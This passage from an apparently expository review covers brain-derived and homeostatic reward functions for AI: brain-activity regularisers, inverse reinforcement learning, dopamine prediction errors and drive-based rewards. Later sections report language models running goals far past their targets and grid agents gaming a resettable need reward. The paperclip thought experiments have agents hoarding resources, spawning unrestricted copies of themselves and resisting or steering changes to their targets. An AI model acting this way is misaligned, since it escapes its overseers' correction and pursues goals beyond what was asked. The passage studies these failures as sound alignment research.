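The EEG may have helped for reasons unrelated to what drivers perceived. Voltages recorded close together in time are related, which could have encouraged the network to represent neighbouring video frames similarly. Shifting each EEG recording by a few minutes could test this, because it would preserve the pattern but break the link with the scenes. Gallo Aquino and colleagues accept that structured noise could explain part of the improvement in both experiments, and leave tests with shuffled or synthetic recordings to future work. Those tests are important because shuffled data achieved between half and nine-tenths of the gain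 in the vision results.

### Brain recordings of moral judgement

A small team of AI safety researchers tried to use fMRI recordings to improve language models' moral judgement. The recordings came from an earlier experiment in which people read short descriptions of moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each on a four-point scale. The team trained four models to predict 1,024 fMRI values from the text, hoping this would make the models' representations more human-like. The models also learned to judge everyday actions in ETHICS, a standard collection of moral scenarios.

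Across about 450 training runs, adding fMRI data did not consistently improve accuracy over training on ETHICS alone. The largest gain was 2.5 percentage points for one model, or 1 point on a harder set of questions, and both were within the range expected by chance.

The team also measured how well the models' internal activity corresponded to the recordings, both overall and in regions associated with moral reasoning. Training on fMRI did not improve this correspondence. Because this method failed to make the models more brain-like, the null result provides little evidence about whether more brain-like models would make better moral judgements.

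The team had hoped to show that fMRI added information beyond the participants' own ratings, but they did not run that comparison, even though the dataset included the ratings. Higher accuracy on ETHICS would not have shown that a model would behave well either, because the test measures whether a model can predict people's verdicts, not whether it acts on them.

### When a regulariser helps and when it harms

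None of these representation-matching experiments isolated reward activity. The vision experiments used visual areas, and the fMRI data on moral judgement covered the whole brain. In the memory task, 31 of the 371 neurons were in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in valuation, but the researchers combined them with neurons from other regions. The experiments also did not train an agent by reinforcement learning. The memory network learned from correct answers. Other researchers had designed the driving network to supply compressed images to a reinforcement learning agent, but Gallo Aquino and colleagues did not train such an agent. The adversarial tests are relevant to safety because an attacker could exploit a classifier's mistakes, but no experiment tested whether a brain-based regulariser stops an agent from taking harmful actions or exploiting a faulty reward. The case for using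 reward activity as a regulariser therefore rests mainly on theory.

The main theoretical advantage is that the task still defines success, which limits how much damage a misleading brain signal can do. Suppose that training always finds the solution with the lowest total loss. A solution with a higher task loss can then win only if it reduces the brain mismatch by enough to compensate. Rearranging the Brain2Model formula gives

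increase in L_task ≤ [α / (1 − α)] × decrease in L_transfer

Reducing the mismatch by 1 can increase the task loss by at most about 0.02 at α = 0.02, and by at most 0.25 at α = 0.2. Similarly, when outputs are penalised and aversion ranges from 0 to 1, the chosen output's reward can be at most λ below the best available. An agent whose only reward is a brain signal has no such limit, so a misleading signal could lead it to choose the worst output.

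Matching internal activity does not require interpreting the signal as approval, whereas a penalty on aversion still needs a decoder that recognises what people dislike. If the recordings are made in advance, the agent also cannot change them by influencing the person. But if a network predicts people's aversion during training, the agent can still learn to produce outputs whose aversiveness the network underestimates.

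The task loss limits only the damage that it measures. Pirlot and colleagues warn that if the people recorded hold racial biases, a network could acquire them from the brain data. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal these biases, because two networks might classify photographs equally accurately while making different mistakes about different groups. The regulariser would favour the network whose representations better matched those of the people recorded.

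Regularising a network with brain activity can also transfer the brain's limits to the network. The mouse data made a classifier more robust by reducing its reliance on fine detail, but the same effect could be dangerous in a system that detects hairline fractures in X-rays. Human recordings could likewise make a network rely less on distinctions that people cannot see, even useful ones. Designers can detect some of this harm by measuring performance at several regularisation strengths, including zero, if their tests include cases where the lost detail matters.

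Even a perfect match between an agent's representations and a person's would not give the agent human values. A con artist may understand a victim's fears very well and use that understanding to deceive the victim. Similarly, an agent could represent harm as people do and still cause it whenever doing so increased its reward.

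## Inferring the brain's reward function

A regulariser based on brain activity leaves the choice of goal to whoever writes the task reward. Mineault and colleagues describe the more ambitious aim of taking the goals themselves from the brain. Researchers would work out what the human brain rewards, build the useful parts, such as concern for others, into a machine, and leave out harmful ones, such as aggression and the pursuit of power. The machine would then need no further brain recordings.

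The proposal assumes that goals transfer to new situations better than behaviour does. If a road closes, an agent that copies a commuter's turns gets lost, while one with the goal of reaching the commuter's office can look for another route. Mineault and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. They argue that a human-like concern for others would keep the machine from causing suffering on that scale, and that a human-like caution about exploring would keep it from making drastic changes even if it had misunderstood the instruction.

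They do not recommend copying human rewards exactly. They would prefer a machine whose goals complement people's, because one with the same goals might compete with people. The brain's reward function is also much harder to write down than the rule for a grid with a cliff. It combines many components, including food, sleep, affection and parental care, and the weight of each depends on the state of the body and changes over a lifetime. People also learn to find some things rewarding, such as money.

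Mineault and colleagues consider several ways to recover the brain's reward function. Researchers could infer it from choices, calculate it from the brain's prediction errors, compare the brain with artificial networks trained for different purposes, or trace the circuits that signal to dopamine neurons how good an event is.

### Inferring rewards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell intended it for modelling how humans and animals learn, and for giving artificial agents a reward function that would make them behave successfully.

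Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if every outcome earns zero, all policies are equally good, so this reward function is consistent with anything a person does. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour earns more reward than every alternative by a margin. This rule excludes the all-zero function, but the analyst chooses the rule rather than deriving it from the data.

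Many later methods use the model of an imperfect expert that Xu and colleagues applied to EEG feedback. With τ set to 1, the probability of choosing action a in state s is

π(a|s) = exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)]

with Q and V defined as before. Suppose someone chooses tea 73% of the time and coffee 27%. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so tea must be worth 1 more than coffee. The rewards could be 1 and 0, or 11 and 10, or −9 and −10.

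When choices have later consequences, the analyst has even more freedom. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) if each action always leads to the same next state. Substituting this into the formula above and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)

The analyst can assign any number to V in each state, and the formula will produce a reward function that reproduces the person's choices exactly. More observations of the same task will make the estimate of π more precise but will not help the analyst choose V.

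One remedy is to fix some of the rewards in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a method that can do this with an "anchor" action. The analyst specifies the anchor's reward in every state, and the method estimates the other rewards relative to it. For example, an analyst modelling a shopper might assume that buying nothing earns zero reward. A suitable anchor is harder to find for the brain, because even sitting still may be restful for one person and boring for another.

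Watching people in several environments also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if actions have sufficiently different consequences across environments, what the analyst learns will transfer to new environments, even if the exact reward function remains unknown.

### Telling a preference from a mistake

All these methods assume something about how competently people pursue what they want. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that we cannot test this assumption from behaviour alone. Suppose the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βr), where r is the option's reward and β is positive for a person who seeks reward and negative for one who avoids it. Because βr = (−β)(−r), reversing the signs of both β and r leaves every choice probability the same. Someone who usually picks tea over coffee may prefer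 tea and choose well, or may prefer coffee and reliably choose badly.

The second explanation is absurd, but the data do not exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simpler explanations is not enough to reject absurd ones, because some are about as simple as the sensible one. In this case, the two differ only by a pair of minus signs.

The same problem arises with more plausible assumptions. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a cautious agent choosing between two places, one with a variable reward and the other with a reliable one. The agent chose the reliable place in nine of ten attempts. The researchers assumed that the agent disliked risk, and their method correctly inferred that both places were rewarding and that one place's reward was more variable. But the same choices would fit an agent that is indifferent to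 risk and finds the variable place less rewarding.

An analyst who uses the wrong model of how people learn can also infer the wrong rewards. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, tested the standard model on 862 people who made 617,871 choices online. On each trial, a person chose one of four options and received between 1 and 100 points, and the number of points available from each option drifted over time. The researchers fitted several models to most of the participants and tested them on 86 others:

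| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best simple reinforcement learning model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with learning rules fitted by a neural network | 60.8% |
| Also takes account of the other options' values | 65.4% |
| Keeps a richer memory of past rewards and actions | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent neural network | 68.3% |

The simple model stores one value for each option and adjusts it by a fraction of the prediction error. It also includes a tendency to repeat or switch actions. Letting a neural network find better learning rules within that structure barely improved the predictions, so the structure itself was limiting them. The successful memory model converts each reward directly into a new value without calculating a prediction error, and its memory of earlier rewards determines how large that value is.

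The difference matters for inferring rewards. Suppose two people have each chosen the same option twice. One received 40 points and then 60, and the other 80 and then 60. The simple model predicts that the second person is more likely to choose the option again, because their average is higher. Eckstein and colleagues found instead that people stayed with an option more often after its reward increased. An analyst who relied on the simple model might conclude that 60 points were worth more to the first person, when the difference was in how people used their memories. The experiment shows that a standard model of learning can be wrong about people even in a simple task designed to suit it. However, it involved only one task, with points on a screen, and does not show that the brain never calculates prediction errors.

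### Working backwards from prediction errors

If dopamine neurons report the prediction error δ, researchers might be able to calculate the reward without a full model of behaviour. Mineault and colleagues suggest rearranging the equation for the prediction error:

r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

Suppose δ is 0.5, γ is 0.9, V(s) is 2 and V(s′) is 3. The reward is then 0.5 − 2.7 + 2 = −0.2. The prediction error was positive although the event was slightly unpleasant, because the animal ended up in a better situation than before.

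The calculation requires the values V(s) and V(s′), which researchers also have to estimate. If each estimate could be wrong by 0.5, r could be off by up to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The true reward could then be between −1.15 and 0.75, so researchers would not know whether the event was rewarding or unpleasant. If both values were too high by 0.5, the errors would mostly cancel and r would be off by only 0.05.

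Better recordings of dopamine would not solve this problem, because different rewards can produce exactly the same prediction errors. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Add the potential-based term from reward shaping to the reward, and subtract Φ from the values:

r̃ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ṽ(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The new prediction error is

δ̃ = r̃ + γṼ(s′) − Ṽ(s)

= r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − γΦ(s′) − V(s) + Φ(s)

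= r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ

Every Φ cancels. In the example, if Φ(s) is 1 and Φ(s′) is 4, the reward changes from −0.2 to 2.4, the value of s from 2 to 1, and the value of s′ from 3 to −1. The prediction error is still 2.4 − 0.9 − 1 = 0.5.

Recording all of learning does not remove the ambiguity unless researchers know the animal's initial values. Both versions adjust their values by the same fraction of the same error, so the values continue to differ by exactly Φ. Adding choice data does not help either, because the extra term lowers the value of every action in a state equally, as in Klassen's proof, and the choice model depends only on the differences between action values.

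The ambiguity is mostly harmless for an engineer who wants to copy the entire reward function, because potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best. Consistent errors in V are mostly harmless for the same reason. If a researcher always overestimates the value of a particular state by 0.5, the effect on the calculated rewards is the same as giving that state a potential of −0.5. The engineer still has to keep track of which state each action leads to and, in a task that ends, make sure that the final state has a potential of zero. Errors that vary from one recording to the next can change which policy is best.

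But Mineault and colleagues want to edit the reward function, and for that purpose the ambiguity is serious. Suppose an animal can either share food, for an immediate reward of 5, or threaten a rival and take the rival's food on the next step. In one account of its brain, the threat earns nothing and the food earns 10. Now give the state in which the rival has backed down a potential of 10, and every other state a potential of zero. With γ at 0.9, the reward for the threat becomes 9 and the reward for taking the food becomes zero:

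| | Reward for the threat | Reward for taking the food | Total value of threatening | Total value after deleting the reward for threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Second account | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Both accounts predict the same choices and the same prediction errors, so an engineer cannot tell from the recordings which is right. To make a machine less aggressive, the engineer might delete the reward for threats. If the second account is right, the machine would then share, because sharing is worth 5 and threatening is worth nothing. If the first is right, there is no such reward to delete, and the machine would keep threatening to get the food.

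To choose between the candidate reward functions, researchers would need to know some of the rewards already or measure the values separately. The valuation signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex might provide the values, but its units are unknown. If the researcher's scale makes every value 20% too high, the calculated rewards contain a potential-based term with Φ = −0.2V, so the ambiguity remains.

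Editing is also difficult because r is a single number. A reward of 2 could be 5 for food minus 3 for fear, or 2 for food alone. To remove one component, engineers would need recordings that separate it from the others.

The calculation also assumes that the recording contains only δ. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) found that dopamine in mice also carried information about movement and about how much reward the mice had been receiving. If a researcher mistook a movement signal for part of δ, the formula would turn it into a reward for moving. This added reward is generally not potential-based, so an agent could learn to move for its own sake. The mice's prediction errors also depended on values inferred from their knowledge of the task, so researchers would have to model that knowledge to estimate V.

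Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also found that rewards strongly influenced what the mice chose next, but activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons when the outcome appeared did not affect later choices. In that task, at least, some of the effect of reward on behaviour did not depend on the dopamine response to the outcome.

### Adding brain recordings to inverse reinforcement learning

Prediction errors cannot identify the reward completely, but they could help to distinguish preferences from mistakes. Reversing the sign of every reward and value also reverses the sign of every prediction error, so the errors could help to show whether someone wanted an outcome or wanted to avoid it. If someone's dopamine neurons fire more when they unexpectedly get tea and less when they unexpectedly get coffee, they are unlikely to prefer coffee. A dip in firing after a lost bet would suggest that a gambler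 had wanted to win and chosen badly. These inferences assume that a burst of firing means "better than expected", which the disputes over dopamine make less certain.

A method that used both behavioural and brain data would search for a single reward function that explains a person's choices and predicts their recorded prediction errors. Mineault and colleagues think this could reduce the ambiguity and the reliance on assumptions about rationality. But in 2024 they found little work of this kind, because researchers had generally inferred rewards from behaviour alone and then compared them with brain activity.

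*Inverse reinforcement learning conditioned on brain scan* (2019) outlines an early design in which one network generates the next fMRI image from earlier ones and another chooses an action based on that image and the state of the environment. In *NeuRL*, Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues (2022) inferred a reward function from rats' behaviour, trained a decoder to estimate that reward from the firing of individual neurons, and applied the decoder to new recordings. They used the recordings only after inferring the reward function, so the neural data could not correct it. If the behaviour fitted several reward functions, the decoder learned to estimate whichever one the method had picked.

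Wu and colleagues checked their method for inferring rewards against dopamine recordings from part of the striatum in mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward. Software divided the mice's movements into ten types, such as grooming and sniffing, and the method inferred how rewarding it was to follow each type with another. The inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with the recorded dopamine, which accounts for about 9% of its variation. In a simulated robot task where the true reward was known, the correlation between the inferred and true total reward was 0.92.

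The low correlation with dopamine is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues compared dopamine with the reward r, but on the standard account dopamine represents δ, so even a perfectly inferred reward might not match it. Their best method also matched the shape of the dopamine distribution fairly well, partly because they had chosen a lopsided family of distributions based on earlier findings about dopamine. They state that their method finds a reward distribution compatible with the behaviour, but they do not claim that it is the only one.

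In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) inferred changing rewards from behaviour alone. They identified a small set of goals that mice switched between while hunting crickets, and tracked how other mice's internal rewards changed as they learned a labyrinth. Their models predicted held-out actions, which is evidence that the inferred goals are useful summaries, but an equivalent reward function with an added potential would have predicted the same actions.

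Applying these methods to people would also require much larger models. Ten kinds of movement are enough to describe a mouse in an empty arena, but not a person choosing a career or looking after a child. Mineault and colleagues say that one of the main weaknesses of inverse reinforcement learning is that it is limited to small sets of states.

### Comparing trained networks with the brain

Researchers can also look for the brain's objectives by comparing it with artificial networks whose objectives are known. They train several networks, each to minimise a different loss function, and measure how well each network's internal activity predicts brain recordings. If a network trained to recognise objects predicts recordings from the visual cortex better than the others do, the visual cortex may have a similar objective.

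This method works only if better guesses about the objective produce better scores. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by their similarity to brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues found that its scores on nine visual datasets stayed about the same for six years, up to 2024, even though networks became much better at recognising objects. On other benchmarks, networks often come close to the maximum score over such a period.

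Mineault and colleagues suggest three reasons. The networks may be too similar to each other, since engineers built most of them for the same practical purposes. The scores may be noisy, because small changes in how researchers calculate them can alter the ranking. Or the tests may not distinguish between objectives. In one study of people listening to podcasts in English, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English matched the listeners' brain activity equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains cannot have been translating German. Both networks had presumably learned features of language that are useful for many purposes.

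Researchers might learn more by testing the candidate networks on pictures or sounds for which the networks predict different brain responses, and by trying a wider range of loss functions. They could also alter brain activity directly to see whether behaviour changes as a network predicts, which they have begun to do in flies.

Comparing networks in this way still requires someone to guess the candidate objectives. To avoid guessing, *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* (Chalk, Tkacik and Marre, 2021) proposes treating the neurons' responses as actions that push the network towards rewarded states, and using inverse reinforcement learning to infer which states those are. The method assumes that the neurons respond optimally, so, as with people, it is difficult to separate rewards from mistakes.

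Even a clear result from the visual cortex would mainly reveal what helps the brain to see, not what a person wants.

### How songbirds learn what to reward

The clearest evidence of how a brain generates a reward comes from zebra finches. A young male memorises the song of an adult tutor, usually by the age of 35 days, and then practises until he can sing something similar. He receives no food for singing well, so his brain must generate the reward by comparing his song with the one he remembers.

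Earlier experiments on adult birds tested this by distorting what the birds heard. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* that dopamine in Area X, the part of the basal ganglia involved in singing, fell after distorted syllables and rose after undistorted ones. The birds were singing normally, so dopamine depended on how the song sounded to them.

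Kasdin and colleagues then recorded dopamine in six young males as they practised a total of 25 syllables between the ages of 61 and 100 days. They measured how far each attempt was from the bird's eventual adult version and compared that distance with the average for the previous 11 attempts. An attempt 8 units away would count as good if the average was 10, but as bad once the average had improved to 6. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25, about a quarter of a second after the syllable began. It therefore behaved like a prediction error, which depends on recent performance, rather than a fixed score for quality.

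Over the next several hundred attempts, a syllable also tended to move towards the versions that had come with more dopamine. This makes the first result slightly weaker evidence for a remembered template. If dopamine strengthened arbitrary features, those features would end up in the adult song, and attempts that resembled the adult song would have come with more dopamine even without a remembered tutor. But Kasdin and colleagues also found higher dopamine when an attempt included a sound from the tutor's syllable that the young bird was still acquiring, which supports the idea of a remembered template.

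Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014) traced part of the circuit in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*. They studied AIV, a region that receives signals from auditory areas and sends signals to the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. AIV neurons responded quickly to disruptive noise while a bird was singing but not when it was silent. Birds with damage to AIV learned their songs poorly.

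Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, built a computer model of how such a circuit could learn to detect mistakes. The simulated neurons hear the tutor's song many times and learn to cancel it out. They then stay mostly quiet when the bird sings correctly and become active when part of its song doesn't match the tutor's. Gong and colleagues derived a reward from this activity and used it to train a simple reinforcement learning agent, which learned to reproduce the pattern of frequencies in adult birds' songs. The circuit is more complicated in real birds. Qi (2024), in *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning*, found that brain areas involved in producing song can also raise dopamine in the song circuit through another chemical messenger, acetylcholine.

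Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may learn some of their rewards in a similar way, including cultural and aesthetic values picked up from others. If so, engineers who wanted to copy a particular adult's values would need to know the circuit and also read the template that the person had learned. A finch raised by a different tutor learns to reward a different song, and a machine with the same mechanism would come to value whatever its designers exposed it to.

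Mineault and colleagues recommend tracing the inputs to dopamine neurons in mice and fruit flies, where scientists can map connections in detail, and combining this with large genetic studies of reward-related behaviour. Researchers have already traced some components of reward in flies and some of the areas that regulate social needs in mice, but they know much less about affection and parental care in people. Most human experiments use gambling or other simple tasks with money, which isolate one mechanism at a time, so Mineault and colleagues call for studies of more natural decisions in which people act on what matters to them.

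## Writing reward functions based on innate drives

Engineers can also model a reward function on a drive such as hunger, or on the feelings people have for one another, without recording brain activity. This avoids the ambiguity of inferring rewards from data, because they know every term in the function and can change one without changing the others. They still have to choose a good theory of the drive, and the agent may learn something they did not intend.

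### Reward as a return to balance

Homeostasis is the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature, water and blood sugar. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a reward function. Each quantity has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive D is the distance between the body's present state and the set point, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

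r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and the animal's state is 6, so the drive is 4. A portion of food worth 3 raises the state to 9 and cuts the drive to 1, for a reward of +3. A second portion raises the state to 12 and the drive to 2, for a reward of −1. The animal therefore does best to stop after the first portion, whereas an agent that earned 3 for every portion would keep eating.

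For several needs, Keramati and Gutkin define the drive as

D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the level of need i, h*ᵢ is its set point, and n and m determine how heavily large deviations count. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the deviation. An animal that is 4 units short of food then earns 16 − 9 = 7 for eating one unit, while an animal that is 2 units short earns only 4 − 1 = 3. If the first animal is also 4 units short of water, eating one unit reduces its drive from about 22.6 to 18.4, a reward of only 4.3. This fits evidence that rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, and that a strong need reduces the appeal of things that satisfy other needs.

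The reward resembles potential-based shaping, with −D as the potential, except for the discount factor. Rearranging the reward gives

r = D(s) − D(s′) = [D(s) − γD(s′)] − (1 − γ)D(s′)

The part in square brackets is potential-based, so it doesn't change the best policy. The remaining part subtracts a fraction 1 − γ of the agent's deviation at every step, which is a tenth if γ is 0.9. An agent that maximises its discounted reward therefore also minimises its discounted deviation from the set point, which is Keramati and Gutkin's central theorem. Without discounting, this penalty disappears, and the agent could nearly starve during the episode without losing any total reward, as long as it ended well fed.

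Digestion is too slow for an animal to judge a meal by its effects, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the benefit from taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. The estimate can be wrong. For example, animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories.

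To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T for very tasty food. If T is 2, the second portion in the example earns −1 + 2 = +1, so the agent eats it. A third would take the state from 12 to 15 and earn −3 + 2 = −1, so the agent stops at 12, above its set point. An agent with an engineered homeostatic reward can also miss its set point, because its sensors only estimate the quantity that the reward is meant to regulate.

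*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses the theory to explain why the dopamine response to the taste of salt depends on whether an animal needs sodium.

### Several needs at once

The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have many goals of this kind. If a designer adds up the amounts achieved, a surplus of one thing can make up for a lack of another. Twenty units of food and no water score the same as ten of each, although the first diet is fatal. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas suggests penalising the squared deviation from each target instead. If both targets are 10, the first diet's penalty is 10² + 10² = 200 and the second's is zero. Seven units of each is too little of both, but the penalty is only 18.

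Balancing also creates problems, several of which Pihlakas lists as unsolved. An agent that always attends to its most urgent need may spend its time running between food and water and get too little of either. It can also keep spending most of its effort on a goal that it can approach only by sacrificing too much, because that goal stays far from its target. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) addresses a related problem, in which an agent moves over a map of several overlapping resources and fails to meet its other needs if it stays where one resource is plentiful. As the title indicates, dividing the agent into modules helped.

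One of the needs in a reward function can be another agent's. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) simulated two agents, only one of which had access to food. That agent could eat or pass food to its partner. Each agent was either well fed or hungry, and a well-fed agent had a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step. An episode ended after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent stayed hungry for ten steps in a row.

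Over 20 training runs for each design, agents that cared only about their own hunger rarely shared, and both soon reached the end of the episode. Letting the agent see whether its partner was hungry made no difference. Agents learned to share only when Yoshida and Man included the partner's drive in the agent's own:

D = D_own + 0.5 × D_partner

In this experiment, being hungry instead of well fed adds about 2.9 to the drive. Feeding a hungry partner therefore reduces the agent's total drive by about 1.5, and feeding itself when hungry reduces it by about 2.9. When an agent with the combined drive could also see its partner's state, it shared more selectively, passing food more often when the partner was hungry.

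In a second environment, the agent had to carry the food to its partner and infer the partner's state from an artificial facial expression, using a network that had learned to read the agent's own expressions. The pair survived for about 350 steps when the agent could perceive the partner's need but the need was not part of its drive, about 2,150 when the need was part of its drive but the agent could not perceive it, and 2,600 to 2,800 when the agent could perceive the need and it was part of its drive.

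Yoshida and Man wrote concern for the partner into the agent's reward by hand, so its learning to help is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that agents failed to help when they could see their partner's hunger but their reward did not depend on it. This supports the earlier point that an agent can represent human needs accurately without having human values.

### Bounded goals for language models

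*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models would keep to bounded goals described in words. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each did ten trials of 100 steps on each of four tasks. At each step, the model read the current state, a separate reward for each goal and the full history of the trial, and replied with one or two numbers.

In the simplest task, each model had to keep one level near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but lost ten times the deviation in points at every step when the level was more than 10 units from the target. Both models largely succeeded.

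With two independent levels to control, both models sometimes drove one level far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels under control for about 40 steps and then began adding to the second at almost every step, whether or not it was below its target. By step 96, that level was 232 above its target of 100. In another trial, the amount added grew by five at a time, from 15 to 325 at step 99, when the level was 10,984 above the target. On that step, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for the excess.

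The next task had two goals that had no upper limit but gave diminishing returns, and the model could divide up to 10 units between them at each step. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from splitting the units evenly to splitting them 9 to 1, then gave all 10 to the first goal for the rest of the trial. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. According to the reward formula, the last 10 units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned about 6.3 if given to the second goal. The model was also losing 460 points per step because the totals were unbalanced.

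The last task was to harvest a resource that regrows. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much. In one trial, GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 but then repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4. According to the regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 at every step without reducing the stock.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to the runaway maximisers of AI safety thought experiments. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the models copied patterns in their own earlier answers. A sequence such as 15, 20, 25, 30 is easy to continue, and the model's context included the full history at every step. Repeating the task with only the current state visible would help distinguish between the two explanations. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that an explicit hint about balancing the goals improved performance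 considerably but did not prevent every failure.

The researchers classified the failures by hand and published selected examples without failure rates, so the work shows that such failures occur but not how often. Both models are also far weaker than the models of late 2026. Nobody trained the models on homeostatic rewards, so the results do not show how an agent trained on them would behave.

### Would a satisfied agent stop making paperclips?

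Pihlakas argues that an agent asked for 100 paperclips would make about that many and then rest. An agent that earns 1 point per paperclip always gains by making another, like the machine in the paperclip thought experiment. If the agent's penalty is instead (N − 100)², where N is the number of paperclips, making another once it has 100 increases the penalty by 1, so satiation removes the motive for endless production.

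Penalising an agent for the squared deviation from a target of 100 paperclips does not remove its motive to protect the paperclips it has. If there is a 1% chance that someone will steal all 100, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 100² = 100. A lock that cuts the risk to 0.1% reduces the expected penalty by 90, and a guard who cuts it to 0.01% reduces it by another 9. Each further measure helps less but still helps, so an agent with no other goals might gather resources without limit to protect its paperclips. Squaring the deviation makes this worse, because a 1% chance of losing everything counts as much as being 10 paperclips short for certain.

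Other goals can supply the missing limit. Suppose the agent also receives a penalty equal to the square of the amount of steel it uses for security. The lock uses 5 units, which adds 25 points to the penalty but saves 90. The guard post would bring the total to 10 units, adding another 75 points to save only 9, so the agent stops at the lock. This works only if the goals cover everything the agent might use. If the agent can build the guard post from a neighbour's fence and no goal penalises using fences, it has no penalty to stop it.

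A commenter on Pihlakas's article also objected that an agent that avoids extreme measures only because it finds effort unpleasant could copy its own code without the part that makes effort unpleasant, then leave the copy to build a fortress around the paperclips. An agent with several goals could do the same and pursue its other goals while the copy worked.

Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but replied that launching such a copy would take resources and that a properly designed copy would inherit all of the original's goals. Pihlakas also argued that the agent need not guard the paperclips forever, because the person who ordered them will probably take them away. These replies describe how a well-designed agent should behave, but satiation alone does not produce that behaviour. Pihlakas accepts this, and describes homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent.

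Pihlakas also expects homeostatic agents to accept correction more readily, because designers can build them to expect their set points to change. Whether they do depends on which set point they use to judge the future. Suppose an agent has a target of 100 paperclips, and its owner may raise the target to 200. If the agent judges the future by its present target, making 200 paperclips after the change incurs a penalty of (200 − 100)² = 10,000, so it has reason to resist the change. If it judges each future by the target in force at the time, it has reason to steer its owner towards targets that are easy to meet. Pihlakas lists designing agents that neither resist nor induce such changes as an open problem.

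### Satisfying the drive without doing the task

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether agents would cheat a homeostatic reward, which might seem safe because the amount it can give is limited. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They were rewarded for reaching the goal, and they also had three needs, which they relieved by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

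Over an episode, these rewards sum to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an agent can never earn more than 0.75 from its needs. Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second grid world, they learned it in all 20 runs without the action and in none of the 20 with it.

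The agents failed to learn the task and their behaviour stayed close to random, even though the reward function favoured solving it. On 200 sample layouts, the best solutions earned a total discounted reward of at least 1.46, whereas the trained agents earned about 0.7. The agents did not overuse the reset action either. When needs grew slowly, they used it on 6 to 10% of steps, less often than an agent choosing among the seven actions at random.

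Resetting the needs probably hindered learning because finding the key and opening the door then earned almost nothing. That would explain why the extra reward stopped helping, but not why agents did worse with it than without it. In one setting, 11 of 20 agents learned the task from the task reward alone, but only 1 of 20 did when they also had resettable needs.

Giving the agent a large enough penalty for each reset solved the problem. A penalty of 0.01 raised the number of successful runs only from 1 to 3 of 20, but with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 succeeded. But designers can only penalise forms of cheating they know about.

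Even without the reset action, some agents got stuck relieving one need over and over. When needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 agents in the first grid world ended up repeatedly picking up objects or switching doors. When needs grew even faster, this behaviour earned a negative total reward because the other needs went unmet. The behaviour did not persist in the second grid world. These results come from small environments and one learning algorithm, but they show that limiting the reward is not enough to keep an agent on its task.

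### The steering subsystem

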